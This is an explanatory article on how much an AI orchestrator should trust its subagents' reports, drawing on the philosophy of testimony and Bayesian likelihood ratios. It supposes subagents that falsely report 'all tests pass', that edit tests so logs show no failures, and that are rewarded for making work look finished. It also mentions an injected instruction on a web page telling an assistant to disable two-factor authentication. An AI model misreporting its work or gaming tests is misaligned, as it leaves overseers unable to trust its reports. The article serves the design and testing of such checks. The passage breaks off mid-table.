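# How much an AI agent should trust what other AI agents tell it

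## What it means for one AI agent to take another's word

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that acts on its surroundings to reach a goal. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses the textbook definition, which adds that an agent acts on its beliefs about those surroundings. Many of those beliefs come from other agents, and often nobody has checked them. Philosophers have long asked when a person may believe something because somebody else said it. They call this field the epistemology of testimony, and its best-known dispute goes back to David Hume and Thomas Reid in the eighteenth century.

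For example, a developer asks a coding agent to fix an online shop whose checkout crashes when a customer enters an expired discount code. The agent writes a short brief and hands it to a second agent, which edits the files, runs some commands and reports in a single message that the crash is gone and all tests pass. Tests are small programs that run the code on known inputs and compare the results with the right answers. The agent that hands out the work is called the orchestrator, and the agent that does one part of it and reports back is called a subagent.

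That message is all the orchestrator learns about how the repair went. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, the documentation for building such systems on the company's Claude models, includes a test-running subagent among its examples and specifies that the intermediate steps stay inside the subagent and only its final message returns. *SearchSwarm* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same arrangement in symbols for a web research system. At step *t*, the main agent takes an action *a<sub>t</sub>* and receives an observation *o<sub>t</sub>*. If the action is to call a subagent with a brief *b*, the subagent works through its own thoughts, actions and observations and ends with a report *r*. The main agent then receives only that report, so *o<sub>t</sub>* = *r*.

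The orchestrator also receives an observation when it searches the web or runs a line of Python. Anything that a search engine, code executor, database or called model sends back is called a tool return, and this includes a subagent's report. Retrieval, which means fetching documents from the web or a store for the model to read before answering, also produces tool returns. So a subagent's claim that "all tests pass" reaches the orchestrator through the same channel as the test program's output would. The orchestrator has to remember for itself that the program's output is a record of a test run, while the subagent's claim is an account of one.

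### Testimony and its neighbours

Testimony here means a claim that a sender asks a receiver to believe because the sender makes it. The same message often contains three other things, and an agent should treat each of them differently.

A subagent's message may also contain an instruction, such as telling the orchestrator to put the new code on the live site at once. AI developers have fairly clear rules about this. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks the sources of instructions, from the company's root rules down through developers and users, and gives tool messages no authority by default, so an instruction inside one counts only as information. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) explicitly applies the same rule to subagents, so an orchestrator should treat what they return as information to evaluate rather than as an order. Such an instruction can still be good evidence. In one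 of OpenAI's examples, an assistant opens a company's security page and finds an instruction to switch off two-factor authentication. The assistant should suspect that someone has tampered with the page and ask the user.

None of this settles how far to believe a message that contains no instruction. For example, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, scans a subagent's final message for text that looks like an instruction before the orchestrator reads it. The scan adds a backslash to imitations of the system's own tags so that they don't work as tags, and it puts a warning line above certain matches, but it never deletes or rewords anything. It doesn't check whether claims are true, so a false report that "all tests pass" reaches the orchestrator unchanged and without a warning.

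The subagent might instead give an argument, writing that the program read a code's expiry date before checking that the code existed, and that the subagent has swapped the two steps. The orchestrator can open the file and check whether the reasoning holds, regardless of who wrote it. Moran's *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) distinguishes believing a statement from believing the speaker. The receiver of an argument can do the first without the second, but the receiver of bare testimony has only the sender to rely on.

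The log that a test program prints is raw data if the orchestrator runs the tests and reads the log itself. If a subagent pastes the same log into a message, the log becomes testimony, because the subagent chose what to paste. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* quotes Robert Audi's point that a person who testifies has to select what to attend to, and can lie or mislead in doing so, while perception involves no comparable choice. Christopher Green objects that people can also arrange fake objects for others to see. The objection also applies to AI agents, since a subagent with permission to edit the tests could make even a genuine log show no failures. Reading the log directly removes one step where things can go wrong, but others remain.

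Whether a language model can testify depends on the definition of testimony, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out several. C. A. J. Coady counts a statement as testimony only if it is evidence and the speaker offers it as evidence, the speaker has the competence or credentials to make it truly, and it bears on an unsettled question for people who need evidence. On that account, an incompetent subagent's word would not be testimony, which is awkward because the subagent's competence is what is in doubt. Peter Graham requires only that the speaker intend the audience to believe in the speaker's competence. But as Marchal and colleagues note, some philosophers deny that AI systems have communicative intentions in the way people do.

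Jennifer Lackey's account avoids this problem by distinguishing two kinds of testimony. Speaker testimony requires that the speaker reasonably intend to convey the information. Hearer testimony requires only that the hearer reasonably take an act of communication as conveying it, at least partly because of its content. A subagent's report that "All tests pass" meets the second condition whatever goes on inside the subagent, and an orchestrator needs nothing more. Moran argues that telling gives a different kind of reason for belief from ordinary evidence, because the speaker freely offers an assurance. Hearer testimony doesn't require that assurance, and if a subagent cannot give it, its report is only evidence, to be weighed like an instrument reading. That seems to be enough for deciding whether to release a repaired checkout.

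### How another model's claims arrive

The direct report is the simplest route: one sender, one receiver, and a message written for the purpose.

Votes and debate turns come from panels. The orchestrator might ask three reviewing agents whether the repair is right and go with the majority, or let them read one another's answers and reply over several rounds. *Social Epistemology*, a chapter in a Rebus Community open textbook, lists whether a vote is testimony as a question about elections. In a panel of models, votes are testimony whenever the orchestrator treats the count as a reason to believe that the repair works. Unlike a bare vote, which comes with no argument, a debate turn usually contains both testimony and argument.

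Testimony is easiest to miss when it arrives through a tool or search result. Suppose the subagent searches for how the shop's payment library treats expired codes and finds a web page that explains it. The search engine has worked properly, but the explanation is still someone's claim, and a model may have written it. Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate that AI generated all or part of about 9% of published US news articles. A tool can also be a model itself. In SearchSwarm, the command that calls a subagent appears in the same list as web search and the Python interpreter.

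Stored notes carry claims from one session to a later one. Next week a new session opens the project's notes file and reads that the checkout tests pass. Anthropic's documentation describes an optional memory setting for subagents, and the company's guide, Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, mentions relays of subagents that pass their state along through files. The writer of the note may well have been the same model. That session is over, though, and somebody may have changed the code since. Philosophers have a human version of this puzzle too: David James Barnett published a paper in 2015 under the title *Is Memory Merely Testimony from One's Former Self?*

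### Defer, discount, verify

To defer is to take the claim as one's own belief. An orchestrator that defers marks the checkout as repaired, tells the developer so and moves on. Linda Zagzebski has a strict view of deference to human authorities, in which the authority's word replaces every other reason one had on the matter. Suppose the orchestrator had noticed that the shop calculates discounts in two places, but the subagent reports changing only one. If the subagent counts as an authority, the orchestrator must disregard that observation under Zagzebski's rule. Lackey and Katherine Dormandy would keep it and treat the authority's word as a very strong reason among others. Their version looks safer for software, because the observation may be the only sign of a mistake.

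Discounting a claim means giving it less than full weight. An orchestrator that does this thinks the repair probably works, holds back the release, and tells the developer that it is relying on a subagent's word. It can also accept a weaker claim than the one in the message. In an example from Sanford Goldberg, a witness says that Jones wore a pink shirt at last night's party, and the listener, who knows that Jones was out of town, concludes only that someone there wore a pink shirt. Similarly, the orchestrator can accept that the subagent ran some tests and that they passed, but leave open whether those were all the tests.

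An orchestrator verifies a subagent's claim by checking it another way before relying on it, for example by running the tests. Asking the subagent whether it is sure does not count, because the answer comes from the same source. Developers can automate the test run. Anthropic's guide describes a script that runs the test suite whenever the agent tries to finish and sends the agent back to work if anything fails. Passing tests confirm only the literal claim, though, and the checkout may still crash on a case that no test covers. To catch such problems, the guide suggests having a fresh subagent, which has not seen the earlier conversation, look for missed cases and for code that fits the tests too closely. The orchestrator must then decide whether to trust that subagent's verdict too, though it has more evidence to go on.

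Verification is easier when the sender cites its sources. Lan and colleagues require their subagents to attach a link to every important conclusion, so that the main agent can open the page and check it. The link alone doesn't verify the conclusion, since a model can invent sources. When Lan and colleagues prepared training data from their system's runs, they filtered out examples in which the model had cited sources that do not exist.

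### Why an agent cannot refuse all testimony

If the orchestrator in the checkout case took nobody's word, to be safe, it would have to read the same files, work out the same repair and run the same commands as the subagent. The developer would have paid for the subagent's work and got nothing from it.

Agents delegate because a model can take only so much text into account at once, a limit known as its context window. Lan and colleagues give their main agent a window of 128,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and each subagent 64,000, and they note that finding a single fact can take many turns of searching. Raw search results would leave the main agent less room for planning and comparing findings. If it redid the subagents' work, it would also lose the time saved by running several of them at once. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of long web research tasks, Lan and colleagues'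 system scored 68.1, against 43.4 for the model it started from. The gap reflects extra training as well as delegation.

AI agents, like people, have to take some things on others' word. Coady pointed out that most of us lack the time and resources to confirm for ourselves what we have heard about history, medicine or biology. Similarly, an orchestrator that reruns every test still relies on whoever wrote the tests.

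The argument is weaker for small jobs. Anthropic's guide advises against delegating a quick fix, or a series of steps that each need the full output of the previous one. An agent loses little by doing such work itself. None of this supports deferring to everything, either. Lan and colleagues warn that errors spread and accumulate when a main agent trusts reports without scrutiny, and they leave it to the main agent to decide between conflicting reports.

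### What to know about the sender

How an agent should respond to a claim depends on what the claim is, what is at stake, and who is making it. Orchestrators do not reliably judge senders well. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) found in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* that orchestrators often rely on the identity a subagent displays rather than on the evidence. An agent should judge a sender by its competence, its honesty about its own work, and its independence from other senders.

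Competence means being good at the particular kind of task in question. A friend can be an excellent source on their own taste in music and a poor one on politics. A subagent can be good at finding a bug and bad at judging whether the repair covers every case. How well a subagent does also depends partly on the orchestrator's instructions, so a report based on a careless brief deserves less trust. Lan and colleagues report that subagents given only a bare task description tend to search aimlessly or to investigate again what the main agent has already confirmed.

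An agent is honest about its own work when its message matches what it did. Even a highly capable subagent could write "all tests pass" after running half of them, or none, and this would mislead the orchestrator just as much whether or not the subagent had anything like an intention to deceive. The surrounding software catches a few such cases. For example, Claude Code marks a subagent's output as partial when the subagent reaches its turn limit, and it never delivers a technical error as if it were a result. In other cases the orchestrator depends on the subagent's own account, and only experiments can show how often such accounts are false.

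When an agent hears from more than one sender, it matters how independent they are. Two senders are independent to the extent that a mistake by one does not make the same mistake more likely in the other. Anthropic's guide recommends a fresh subagent for reviews because it does not inherit the main conversation's assumptions and blind spots. This is true, but the subagent still has any blind spots that come from training. The subagents in SearchSwarm are the same model as the main agent, started with an empty context, and Lan and colleagues even say that the whole arrangement can count as a single agent managing its context. If two such subagents both approve the checkout repair, the second approval is worth less than one from a reviewer that was trained differently.

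## Should a model's word be believed by default?

In the checkout example, the orchestrator reads that all tests pass. It has no particular reason to doubt this report, and may have none to trust it. Philosophers disagree about whether a person in that position may simply believe what they are told, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an exact rule for each side.

Reductionists hold that a hearer is justified in believing what a speaker says if and only if the hearer has positive reasons to think the testimony reliable and has no undefeated defeater. Those reasons cannot ultimately rest on testimony. A defeater is evidence that removes or weakens the reason for believing a report, such as a log that shows a failed test. It is defeated if something explains it away, such as the discovery that the log predates a repair. Anti-reductionists require only that the hearer have no undefeated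 defeater, so the hearer may believe the speaker by default.

Under both rules, the orchestrator may believe a subagent with a good record but not one whose claims conflict with the log. The rules differ when the orchestrator knows nothing about the subagent.

### The arguments for each rule

Hume thought that trust in testimony comes only from observing that witnesses usually turn out to be right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the inference this requires. Applied to a subagent, it runs as follows: the subagent reports that the tests pass; it, or senders like it, have usually been right about such things; so the tests probably pass. The conclusion is only as well supported as the claim about past reliability. This view is called reductionism because it holds that the support testimony gives reduces to support from perception, memory and inference.

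Reductionists differ over how general the record has to be. Global reductionists want evidence that testimony in general is usually true, while local reductionists want evidence about this speaker, on this kind of subject, on this occasion. Elizabeth Fricker defends the local version and argues that testimony is too mixed a category for one overall success rate to mean much. Her version also suits AI agents better, because knowing that models are usually right would do little to help the orchestrator judge a subagent's account of its own test run.

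Reid argued that trust does not grow out of experience, because small children believe almost everything and learn from experience when not to. If trust did come from experience, it would be weakest in childhood and get stronger with age. He concluded that people have a natural disposition to tell the truth and another to believe what they hear, along with some sense of when to withhold belief. People trust their eyes without first proving that they work, and Reid thought testimony deserved similar treatment, although he admitted that testimony relies on a person's authority and eyesight does not.

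Coady and Tyler Burge tried to defend the presumptive right without relying on human nature. Coady imagines a visitor trying to learn the language of Martians. The visitor can match their words to things only by assuming that what they say about their surroundings is mostly true. Coady argues that anyone who can understand testimony must therefore already take it to be generally reliable. Burge argues that when a statement makes sense and someone presents it as true, it appears to come from a rational source. Since reason is a guide to truth, he concludes, the hearer may accept the statement unless something counts against it.

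Peter Graham's reply to Coady describes people who are honest and understand one another perfectly, but perceive or remember so poorly that they are wrong about most things beyond their immediate surroundings. Burge's critics ask why a hearer may assume that the rational source is working properly. Both objections are stronger when the sender is a language model, because a model can write a clear and confident sentence about a test run that never happened.

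### The main objections

Critics of reductionism usually object that almost nobody could meet its standard. A hearer may ask Bill whether Alice is reliable, then ask Carly whether Bill is, so most of what passes for confirmation of testimony is more testimony. James Van Cleve replies that he has personally checked thousands of claims, including the existence of the Grand Canyon and many reports that there was beer in the fridge. He thinks how many of the checks came out well matters, not the proportion of his beliefs he has checked.

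That reply works only if the claims we have checked resemble the ones we haven't, and a claim about beer in the fridge is not much like a claim about ancient history. Local reductionists avoid this problem but have trouble explaining why a traveller who asks a stranger for directions to a hotel in a foreign city seems entitled to believe the answer, despite knowing nothing about the stranger. Tim Kenyon argues that the traveller knows more than it appears, because the situation itself indicates how likely a good answer is. Van Cleve accepts that children's early beliefs are justified only in a practical sense, while Fricker exempts children from the rule during their development.

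Critics usually charge anti-reductionists with gullibility. Fricker points out that their view would let a reader believe an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website, as long as the reader had no evidence against the post. In Lackey's example, aliens drop a notebook that appears to say, in English, that tigers have eaten some of their friends. The reader has no evidence against the story, but also has no idea whether the aliens use English words as people do or whether they are being ironic.

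Some anti-reductionists accept that the reader may believe the notebook. Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson give a better answer: the hearer must also watch for defeaters. Fricker thinks a duty to monitor speakers belongs to the reductionist side of the dispute, and she may well be right. An orchestrator that has to watch for signs of a false report needs some idea of what those signs are, and that is already a modest body of evidence about subagents.

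Lackey's position lies between the two. The hearer needs some positive reasons, but they only have to be strong enough that relying on the speaker is not irrational. The speaker must also be reliable. In the checkout case, the orchestrator might have a weak reason to believe the subagent, such as that the developer set it up to run tests. The orchestrator's belief would then be justified if the subagent does report test runs accurately.

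The orchestrator can't see whether the subagent meets that condition. David James Barnett raised a related difficulty for some philosophers who tie justification to reliability. Suppose Rebecca, who is reliable, says one road is jammed, and Umar, who is not, says another is clear. If a hearer can't tell which of them is reliable, it seems odd that the hearer is justified in believing Rebecca but not Umar. An orchestrator should decide what to do based on the information it has, but whether the whole system ends up with true beliefs depends on how reliable its subagents are, which a developer can measure even when the orchestrator can't.

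### Evidence or assurance

Reductionists treat a speaker's words as evidence. Moran and other defenders of the assurance view think this misses what is special about telling. A fingerprint is evidence that someone was in the room, whatever that person intended, but an assurance counts in favour of a claim only because the speaker means it to. Jonathan Adler, in an older entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the difference with an example from Kant. If a man packs a suitcase in front of a friend to make the friend think he is leaving, he lets the friend draw the conclusion. If he instead says he is leaving, he invites the friend to believe him and takes responsibility for whether it is true.

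In Lackey's objection, someone tells a friend that the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn overhears. The speaker has assured only the friend, yet if both listeners know the same things about the speaker, the friend's belief seems no better supported than Evelyn's. Similarly, a monitoring model might read a copy of the subagent's message to the orchestrator. The subagent did not address the monitor, but the message gives the monitor as much reason to think that the tests passed as it gives the orchestrator.

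Even with a real assurance, the receiver would still have to decide whom to rely on. Goldberg notes that a hearer may have a duty to choose the right person, much as a client has to choose a competent lawyer.

Other philosophers hold that the hearer inherits the speaker's own evidence. On their account, if a subagent saw the tests pass and reports it, the orchestrator's belief rests on that observation. Nick Leonard gives a counterexample in which two detectives each report that there was exactly one thief. One has strong evidence against Steph and the other has strong evidence against Seth, but neither shares it. The listener seems justified in believing that there was one thief, even though the detectives' combined evidence does not support it. An orchestrator could easily end up in the same position if two subagents report that a single bug causes the crash, one because it found a fault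 in the discount code and the other because it found one in the login code. If they send only their conclusions, the orchestrator never learns that there may be two bugs.

### Whether a model can testify

All of this assumes that there is a speaker. *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (Freiman, 2024) identifies three assumptions that lead most philosophers to deny that machines can testify. A testifier must intend to testify, be open to judgement as a rational and responsible agent, and be something people can trust in the full sense, in which betrayal is possible. Fricker calls automated railway announcements "fake testimony", but she does not think passengers should stop believing them, because learning that a machine produced an announcement leaves their grounds for believing it intact.

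Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, make the argument from responsibility in detail. They borrow the philosopher Robert Brandom's idea that asserting something commits the speaker to defending it with reasons and acting on it. A two-year-old who confidently announces that the house is on fire has not really made the claim, because the child has no idea what it would require anyone to do. Only an agent that others can hold responsible can make such commitments, and most writers on AI ethics agree that nobody can hold a machine morally responsible. Sparrow and Flenady conclude that machines can't assert anything, and that their outputs give no reason for belief unless a human vouches for the machine.

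Sparrow and Flenady's main example suggests that "worthless" is too strong. Brandom describes a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red" when it sees something red. The parrot makes no judgement and works like a measuring instrument, but Brandom allows a listener who knows about the correlation to infer that something red is nearby. Sparrow and Flenady accept that a person can watch a machine over time, find that its outputs track something, and vouch for it on that basis. The correlation then provides the evidence, and the person who vouched is responsible if the machine is wrong.

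That question still matters for a chain of agents. An orchestrator is a machine too, so on this argument it can't vouch for its subagents, and a report may pass through many agents before it reaches anyone who can. The developer who answers for the result may never have seen the message that caused the mistake. Sparrow and Flenady worry that people will unfairly become responsible for claims they had no way to check. They also observe that ChatGPT could state that red things are coloured but could not stop at a red light. Current agents do act on some of what they write, for example by holding back a release after reporting a failed test. This narrows the gap between stating and acting, but not the gap in responsibility.

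Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, reach a similar verdict with a more precise test. A system can assert only if its outputs have the function of describing something and the agents it interacts with can sanction it. A language model that has only been pre-trained to continue text fails the first condition. A model fine-tuned for correctness, or for faithfulness to its sources, may meet the first condition but still fails the second, so Butlin and Viebahn do not think it can assert. People can, however, use it to generate assertions on their own behalf.

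*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (Almotahari, 2025) adds a moral argument. Cooperative speakers respect each other's goals in the conversation, and anyone who receives that respect owes it in return. People don't owe language models this respect, so models don't really have it to give and can't make the sort of assertion that depends on it. Models may be "indicators", like reliable clocks, rather than informants. But this is an indirect way to decide whether to believe a model's report about a test run, since the report can be accurate whatever people owe the model.

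Others think that chatbots do make assertions. Almotahari lists nine works that take this view, and quotes Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller, who ask why an airport loudspeaker announcement is an assertion when it comes from an employee but not when it comes from a computer. Christopher Green, who wrote the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, gives four conditions for putting two beliefs in the same category: they must have the same content, have the same standing as knowledge or justified belief, come from the same ability in the hearer, and feel the same to the hearer. A warning from a credit card company's computer can match one from an employee in all four ways, so Green counts both as testimony.

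### Treating a model as an instrument or as a testifier

If a model is not a witness, it might seem natural to treat it as an instrument. *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI* (Freiman, 2023) reviews three accounts of how people gain knowledge from instruments. Keith Lehrer says the user must accept that the instrument is trustworthy and be able to answer objections to that. Ernest Sosa says the user builds up support for the instrument's reliability through repeated success. Alan Millar relies on the user's ability to recognise what a sign indicates, as when a driver reads a fuel gauge whose needle moves because of the fuel in the tank.

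Freiman argues that none of these accounts fits a system that talks, because they concern signs and leave out both the content of a sentence and the user's dependence on other people. The concept of testimony covers content but assumes a human speaker. Freiman therefore proposed a third category, "technology-based beliefs", and developed a related notion of AI-testimony in the 2024 paper. AI-testimony must state or imply a proposition, an AI must generate it without direct human involvement, and the hearer must experience it much as they would a person's testimony.

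The condition about experience helps little when the hearer is a model. A thermometer reading, a test log and a subagent's report can all reach an orchestrator as text, so similarity to human speech can't distinguish them. More generally, as Iizuka (2024) points out in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, the category of technology-based beliefs comes without any account of when such beliefs are justified, which a receiver needs.

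A Virginia Tech thesis, *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), defends a simpler policy of leaving the concept of testimony alone and reasoning about AI systems as if they were human testifiers, in the way that scientists use models. The thesis draws on Mary Hesse's work on scientific analogies, which distinguishes the respects in which an analogy holds from those in which it fails and those not yet settled. Under this policy, an orchestrator can ask of a subagent what it would ask of a human assistant, provided that somebody keeps track of where the comparison fails.

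Iizuka focuses on the receiver rather than the sender. A receiver that hears *p* and believes *p* takes the output at face value, which amounts to treating the source as a testifier. Otherwise the receiver treats the source as an instrument and infers something else from its output. For example, someone who has set a clock ten minutes fast and reads 1:55 knows that it is about 1:45. The clock can be wrong as long as it is stable, meaning that its output varies with the facts in a constant way. In Iizuka's experience, ChatGPT often chose the wrong Japanese word for philosophical terms such as "defeat", but its mistakes followed patterns, so a user who knew the patterns could correct the translation.

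Iizuka also calculates what a receiver gains by filtering claims before taking them at face value. Let *a* be the probability that the AI's claim is true, and let *b* be the probability that the receiver judges it correctly, believing it if it is true and ignoring it if it is false. The probability that a claim is true, given that the receiver believes it, is

*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

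With *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.9, this is 0.54 / 0.58, or about 93%. A receiver who judges well can therefore form mostly true beliefs from a mediocre source. If the receiver can only guess, *b* is 0.5 and the result falls to 60%.

The formula assumes that the receiver is as good at spotting false claims as at recognising true ones. This may not hold for two agents built on the same model, because the receiver may find the sender's mistakes plausible. If the receiver still believes 90% of the true claims but rejects only half of the false ones, the same arithmetic gives 0.54 / 0.74, so about 73% of the claims it believes are true.

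### A thermometer, a code executor, a search summary and a subagent

A thermometer that shows 26°C makes no claim, so the presumptive right to believe what one is told does not apply. Sosa thinks that people may trust their senses by default but need some basis for trusting an instrument, such as a run of good results or the word of others who have used it. Likewise, an agent that reads a temperature sensor needs grounds to think that the sensor is stable, and it should believe only that the temperature is roughly 26°C.

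The code executor prints words, so it looks more like a speaker, but a programmer wrote the test program's "14 passed" message in advance, and the program prints it when certain conditions hold. Freiman excludes such pre-made messages, including a defibrillator's spoken instructions, from AI-testimony. The orchestrator can therefore treat the line as an instrument reading and consider what makes it appear. Given that the project has 40 tests, it should infer that the other 26 failed or did not run, even though that information is not in the line.

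A search summary is different, because a model composes it from pages that other people or models wrote. Freiman counts it as AI-testimony even when a virtual assistant simply looks up the number of COVID-19 vaccine doses on a World Health Organization dashboard and reports it. The receiver of a summary depends on two senders. The page's author may be wrong about how the payment library treats expired codes, and the model may misreport a correct page. If the summary cites a respected source, the receiver has a reason to trust the page but still needs one to trust the model's account of it.

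The positions give different advice about the subagent's report. An anti-reductionist who counts it as testimony would let the orchestrator believe it. A local reductionist would first ask how often this subagent is right when it describes its own work. Sparrow and Flenady would ask which person takes responsibility for the report. On Iizuka's approach, the orchestrator could ask what is reliably true when the subagent writes a given sentence. If the subagent writes "all tests pass" whenever the tests it chose to run have passed, the orchestrator should believe only that those tests passed, and find out which tests the subagent left out. This is probably the most useful of the four answers, but someone has to discover the pattern first.

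### When the receiver is also a model

These philosophers mostly had human hearers in mind. Applying their premises to two AI agents produces inferences rather than experimental results.

Adler gives the clearest account of what default trust relies on. His Default Rule lets a hearer accept an assertion under normal conditions unless they have a special reason to object. It applies best to simple matters such as the time, directions or sports scores, where speakers can easily know the answer and have little motive to deceive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, speakers follow norms of truthfulness because they expect others to, and those who break them face disapproval and owe an apology or excuse. Hearers can seldom check a claim mid-conversation. If such claims were mostly false, people who acted on them would keep failing and would stop believing them so readily.

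Shared norms give an agent some reason to believe another by default. Developers fine-tune models to be correct and to stay faithful to sources, so two agents may well have learned the same norms. But norms support trust only to the extent that senders follow them. A model that answers users' questions truthfully may still describe its own work inaccurately to another agent, and only measurement can show how often this happens.

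The sanctions that discourage people from making false claims mostly do not carry over to AI agents. A subagent's session usually ends with its report, so the orchestrator's disapproval has no effect on it. The orchestrator can discard the report and call another subagent, and the developer can retrain or replace the model. Training can also penalise false reports in advance, but only those the graders catch, and a convincing false report may be rewarded as a success. An agent with a lasting identity that lost work whenever others caught it making a false claim would be closer to the kind of speaker Butlin and Viebahn describe.

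Whether agents share an interest in truth depends on who runs them. An orchestrator and its subagent work on the same task for the same developer, so they are close to Adler's simple cases, except that training may have rewarded making work look finished. The shop's purchasing agent and a supplier's sales agent work for different employers. Adler notes that hearers learn not to trust used-car salesmen by default, and the purchasing agent should treat the sales agent's claims about price and quality the same way.

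Adler's point about checking often fails for software, because an orchestrator can rerun a test suite before it replies. When checking is that easy, there is much less reason to believe a report by default. The argument from failure is also weaker. People remember acting on bad directions, but an orchestrator that starts each session afresh retains nothing from earlier ones unless someone stores the outcome. AI agents' readiness to believe one another is therefore not evidence that their reports are usually true.

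Coady's and Burge's arguments are the weakest when applied to models. A model learned to understand English from its training data, before it received any messages from this sender, so its understanding is no evidence that the sender is reliable. A well-formed sentence is also weak evidence of careful work when the sender can produce one just as easily without doing the work.

An AI agent has no general right to believe what another agent tells it, but evidence can justify believing one kind of claim from one kind of sender by default. Such evidence is easier to collect about models than about people. Iizuka notes that a user can repeatedly ask a model slightly different versions of a question, which would be rude to do to a person, and that many users of the same system can share what they learn about its quirks. A developer can also test a subagent on a thousand tasks with known results.

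The orchestrator may know about those results only because its instructions mention them. A strict reductionist would object that this is also testimony. One reply draws on Goldberg, who argues that young children can know what adults tell them partly because their caretakers shield them from bad testimony. Similarly, an orchestrator can depend on the developer's tests and the software around it, as long as the developer has actually done the tests.

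An orchestrator can't leave everything to the developer, though. Lackey describes a man named Quinn who believes whatever his friend Kevin says. When Kevin truthfully says he is moving to Brooklyn, Quinn believes it but doesn't know it, because he would have believed Kevin even with massive evidence that Kevin was lying. An orchestrator that accepts every report has the same problem, even when the reports are true. A developer can test for this by replacing a true report with a false one that contradicts files the orchestrator has already read, and seeing whether the orchestrator notices.

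Fred Dretske makes a matching demand on the sender. In his example, a wine expert knows that Medoc comes from Bordeaux but wrongly thinks that Chianti does too. When the expert pours a Medoc and tells a novice that it is a Bordeaux, Dretske says, the novice does not learn this, because the expert would have said the same about a Chianti. The developer can test a subagent for this fault by breaking the checkout code on purpose and seeing whether the subagent still reports that all tests pass.

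## How far a single report should move a belief

If the developer repeats that test many times, on both working and broken code, they can measure how often the subagent reports "all tests pass" when that is true and how often it does so when that is false. An orchestrator that knows both rates can calculate how far the report should move its belief.

### Prior odds and the likelihood ratio

Let *T* be the claim that all tests pass and *R* the subagent's report that they do. Before the report, the orchestrator gives *T* some probability P(*T*), its prior. Bayes' theorem gives the probability after the report, the posterior:

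P(*T* | *R*) = P(*R* | *T*) × P(*T*) / P(*R*)

The theorem holds equally for the claim that some test fails:

P(not *T* | *R*) = P(*R* | not *T*) × P(not *T*) / P(*R*)

Dividing one equation by the other removes P(*R*), and what remains is a rule about odds:

P(*T* | *R*) / P(not *T* | *R*) = [P(*T*) / P(not *T*)] × [P(*R* | *T*) / P(*R* | not *T*)]

The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false.

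Suppose the orchestrator is 70% sure that the tests pass, which is odds of 0.70 to 0.30, or about 2.33. The subagent reports a pass 98% of the time when the tests pass. If it also reports a pass 40% of the time when they fail, the likelihood ratio is 0.98 / 0.40 = 2.45, so a reported pass raises the odds to about 5.7 and the probability to only about 85%. If the subagent gives false passes just 5% of the time, the ratio is 19.6 and the probability rises to about 98%.

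Both versions of the subagent recognise a passing run equally well, so the whole difference comes from the false alarms. If the developer improved the 98% to 100% and left the false alarms at 40%, the orchestrator's belief would rise by less than half a percentage point. Halving the false alarms to 20% would raise it to about 0.92. A developer who tests a subagent only on working code therefore measures the less important of the two rates.

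A report of failure from the same subagent deserves much more weight. Even the version that often reports false passes reports a failure only 2% of the time when the tests pass, compared with 60% when they don't. A report of failure therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1/30, which lowers the orchestrator's confidence that the tests pass from 70% to about 7%.

The likelihood ratio also carries over to new kinds of work better than reliability, the share of a sender's claims that are true. If 70 of 100 jobs succeed, the subagent with many false alarms would report about 69 true passes and 12 false ones, so 85% of its pass reports would be true. On harder work, where only 20 of 100 jobs succeed, the same behavior would produce about 20 true passes and 32 false ones, so only 38% would be true. An orchestrator that applied the 85% figure to the harder jobs would trust the pass reports far too much.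 It should keep the likelihood ratio and choose a new prior, though the ratio may also get worse if failures on hard jobs are more difficult to spot.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log-odds of a probability *p* are log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below. With natural logarithms, a prior of 0.70 has log-odds of about 0.85, a likelihood ratio of 2.45 adds about 0.90, and the total of 1.74 corresponds to the same 0.85 probability as before. The report adds 0.90 whatever the prior was, but the change in probability depends on the prior. The same report moves a receiver from 50% to 71%, but from 95% only to 98%. Because the shift in log-odds doesn't depend on the prior, log-odds are a good unit for checking whether a model reacts too much or too little to reports.

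### Questions with four possible answers

A sender who is right half the time on yes-or-no questions is no better than a coin. On a multiple-choice question with four options, the same success rate is quite informative. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, consider a predictor that picks the correct option with probability *r* and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. If option C is correct, the predictor names C with probability *r*. If some other option is correct, it names C with probability (1 − *r*) / 3. The likelihood ratio is one divided by the other, so the log-odds of C should shift by

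log(3*r* / (1 − *r*)).

At *r* = 25% the predictor is guessing, and the shift is zero. At 50% the shift is about 1.1, which raises a receiver's probability for C from 40% to 67%. Below 25% the shift is negative, because a prediction from a predictor that does worse than chance is evidence against the option it names. The probabilities of the other three options stay in the same proportion to one another.

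### When the sender's reliability is unknown

All of this assumes that the orchestrator knows how the subagent behaves. If it doesn't, a report can be evidence about the sender as well as about the claim. Someone who hears a stranger say that the Earth is flat will usually trust the stranger less. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann built a model of this two-way reasoning, and *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares it with a later one by Erik Olsson.

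Bovens and Hartmann assume that a sender is either reliable and always reports the truth, or unreliable and makes a given claim with some fixed probability *a*, whether or not it is true. The receiver doesn't know which kind of sender it has.

For example, a subagent changes one line and reports that this was the only bug in the whole payment system. The orchestrator had given that a 10% chance, is 50% sure that the subagent is reliable, and sets *a* at 0.5. There are four possibilities:

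| Claim | Sender | Probability before the report | Chance of this report | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Reliable | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
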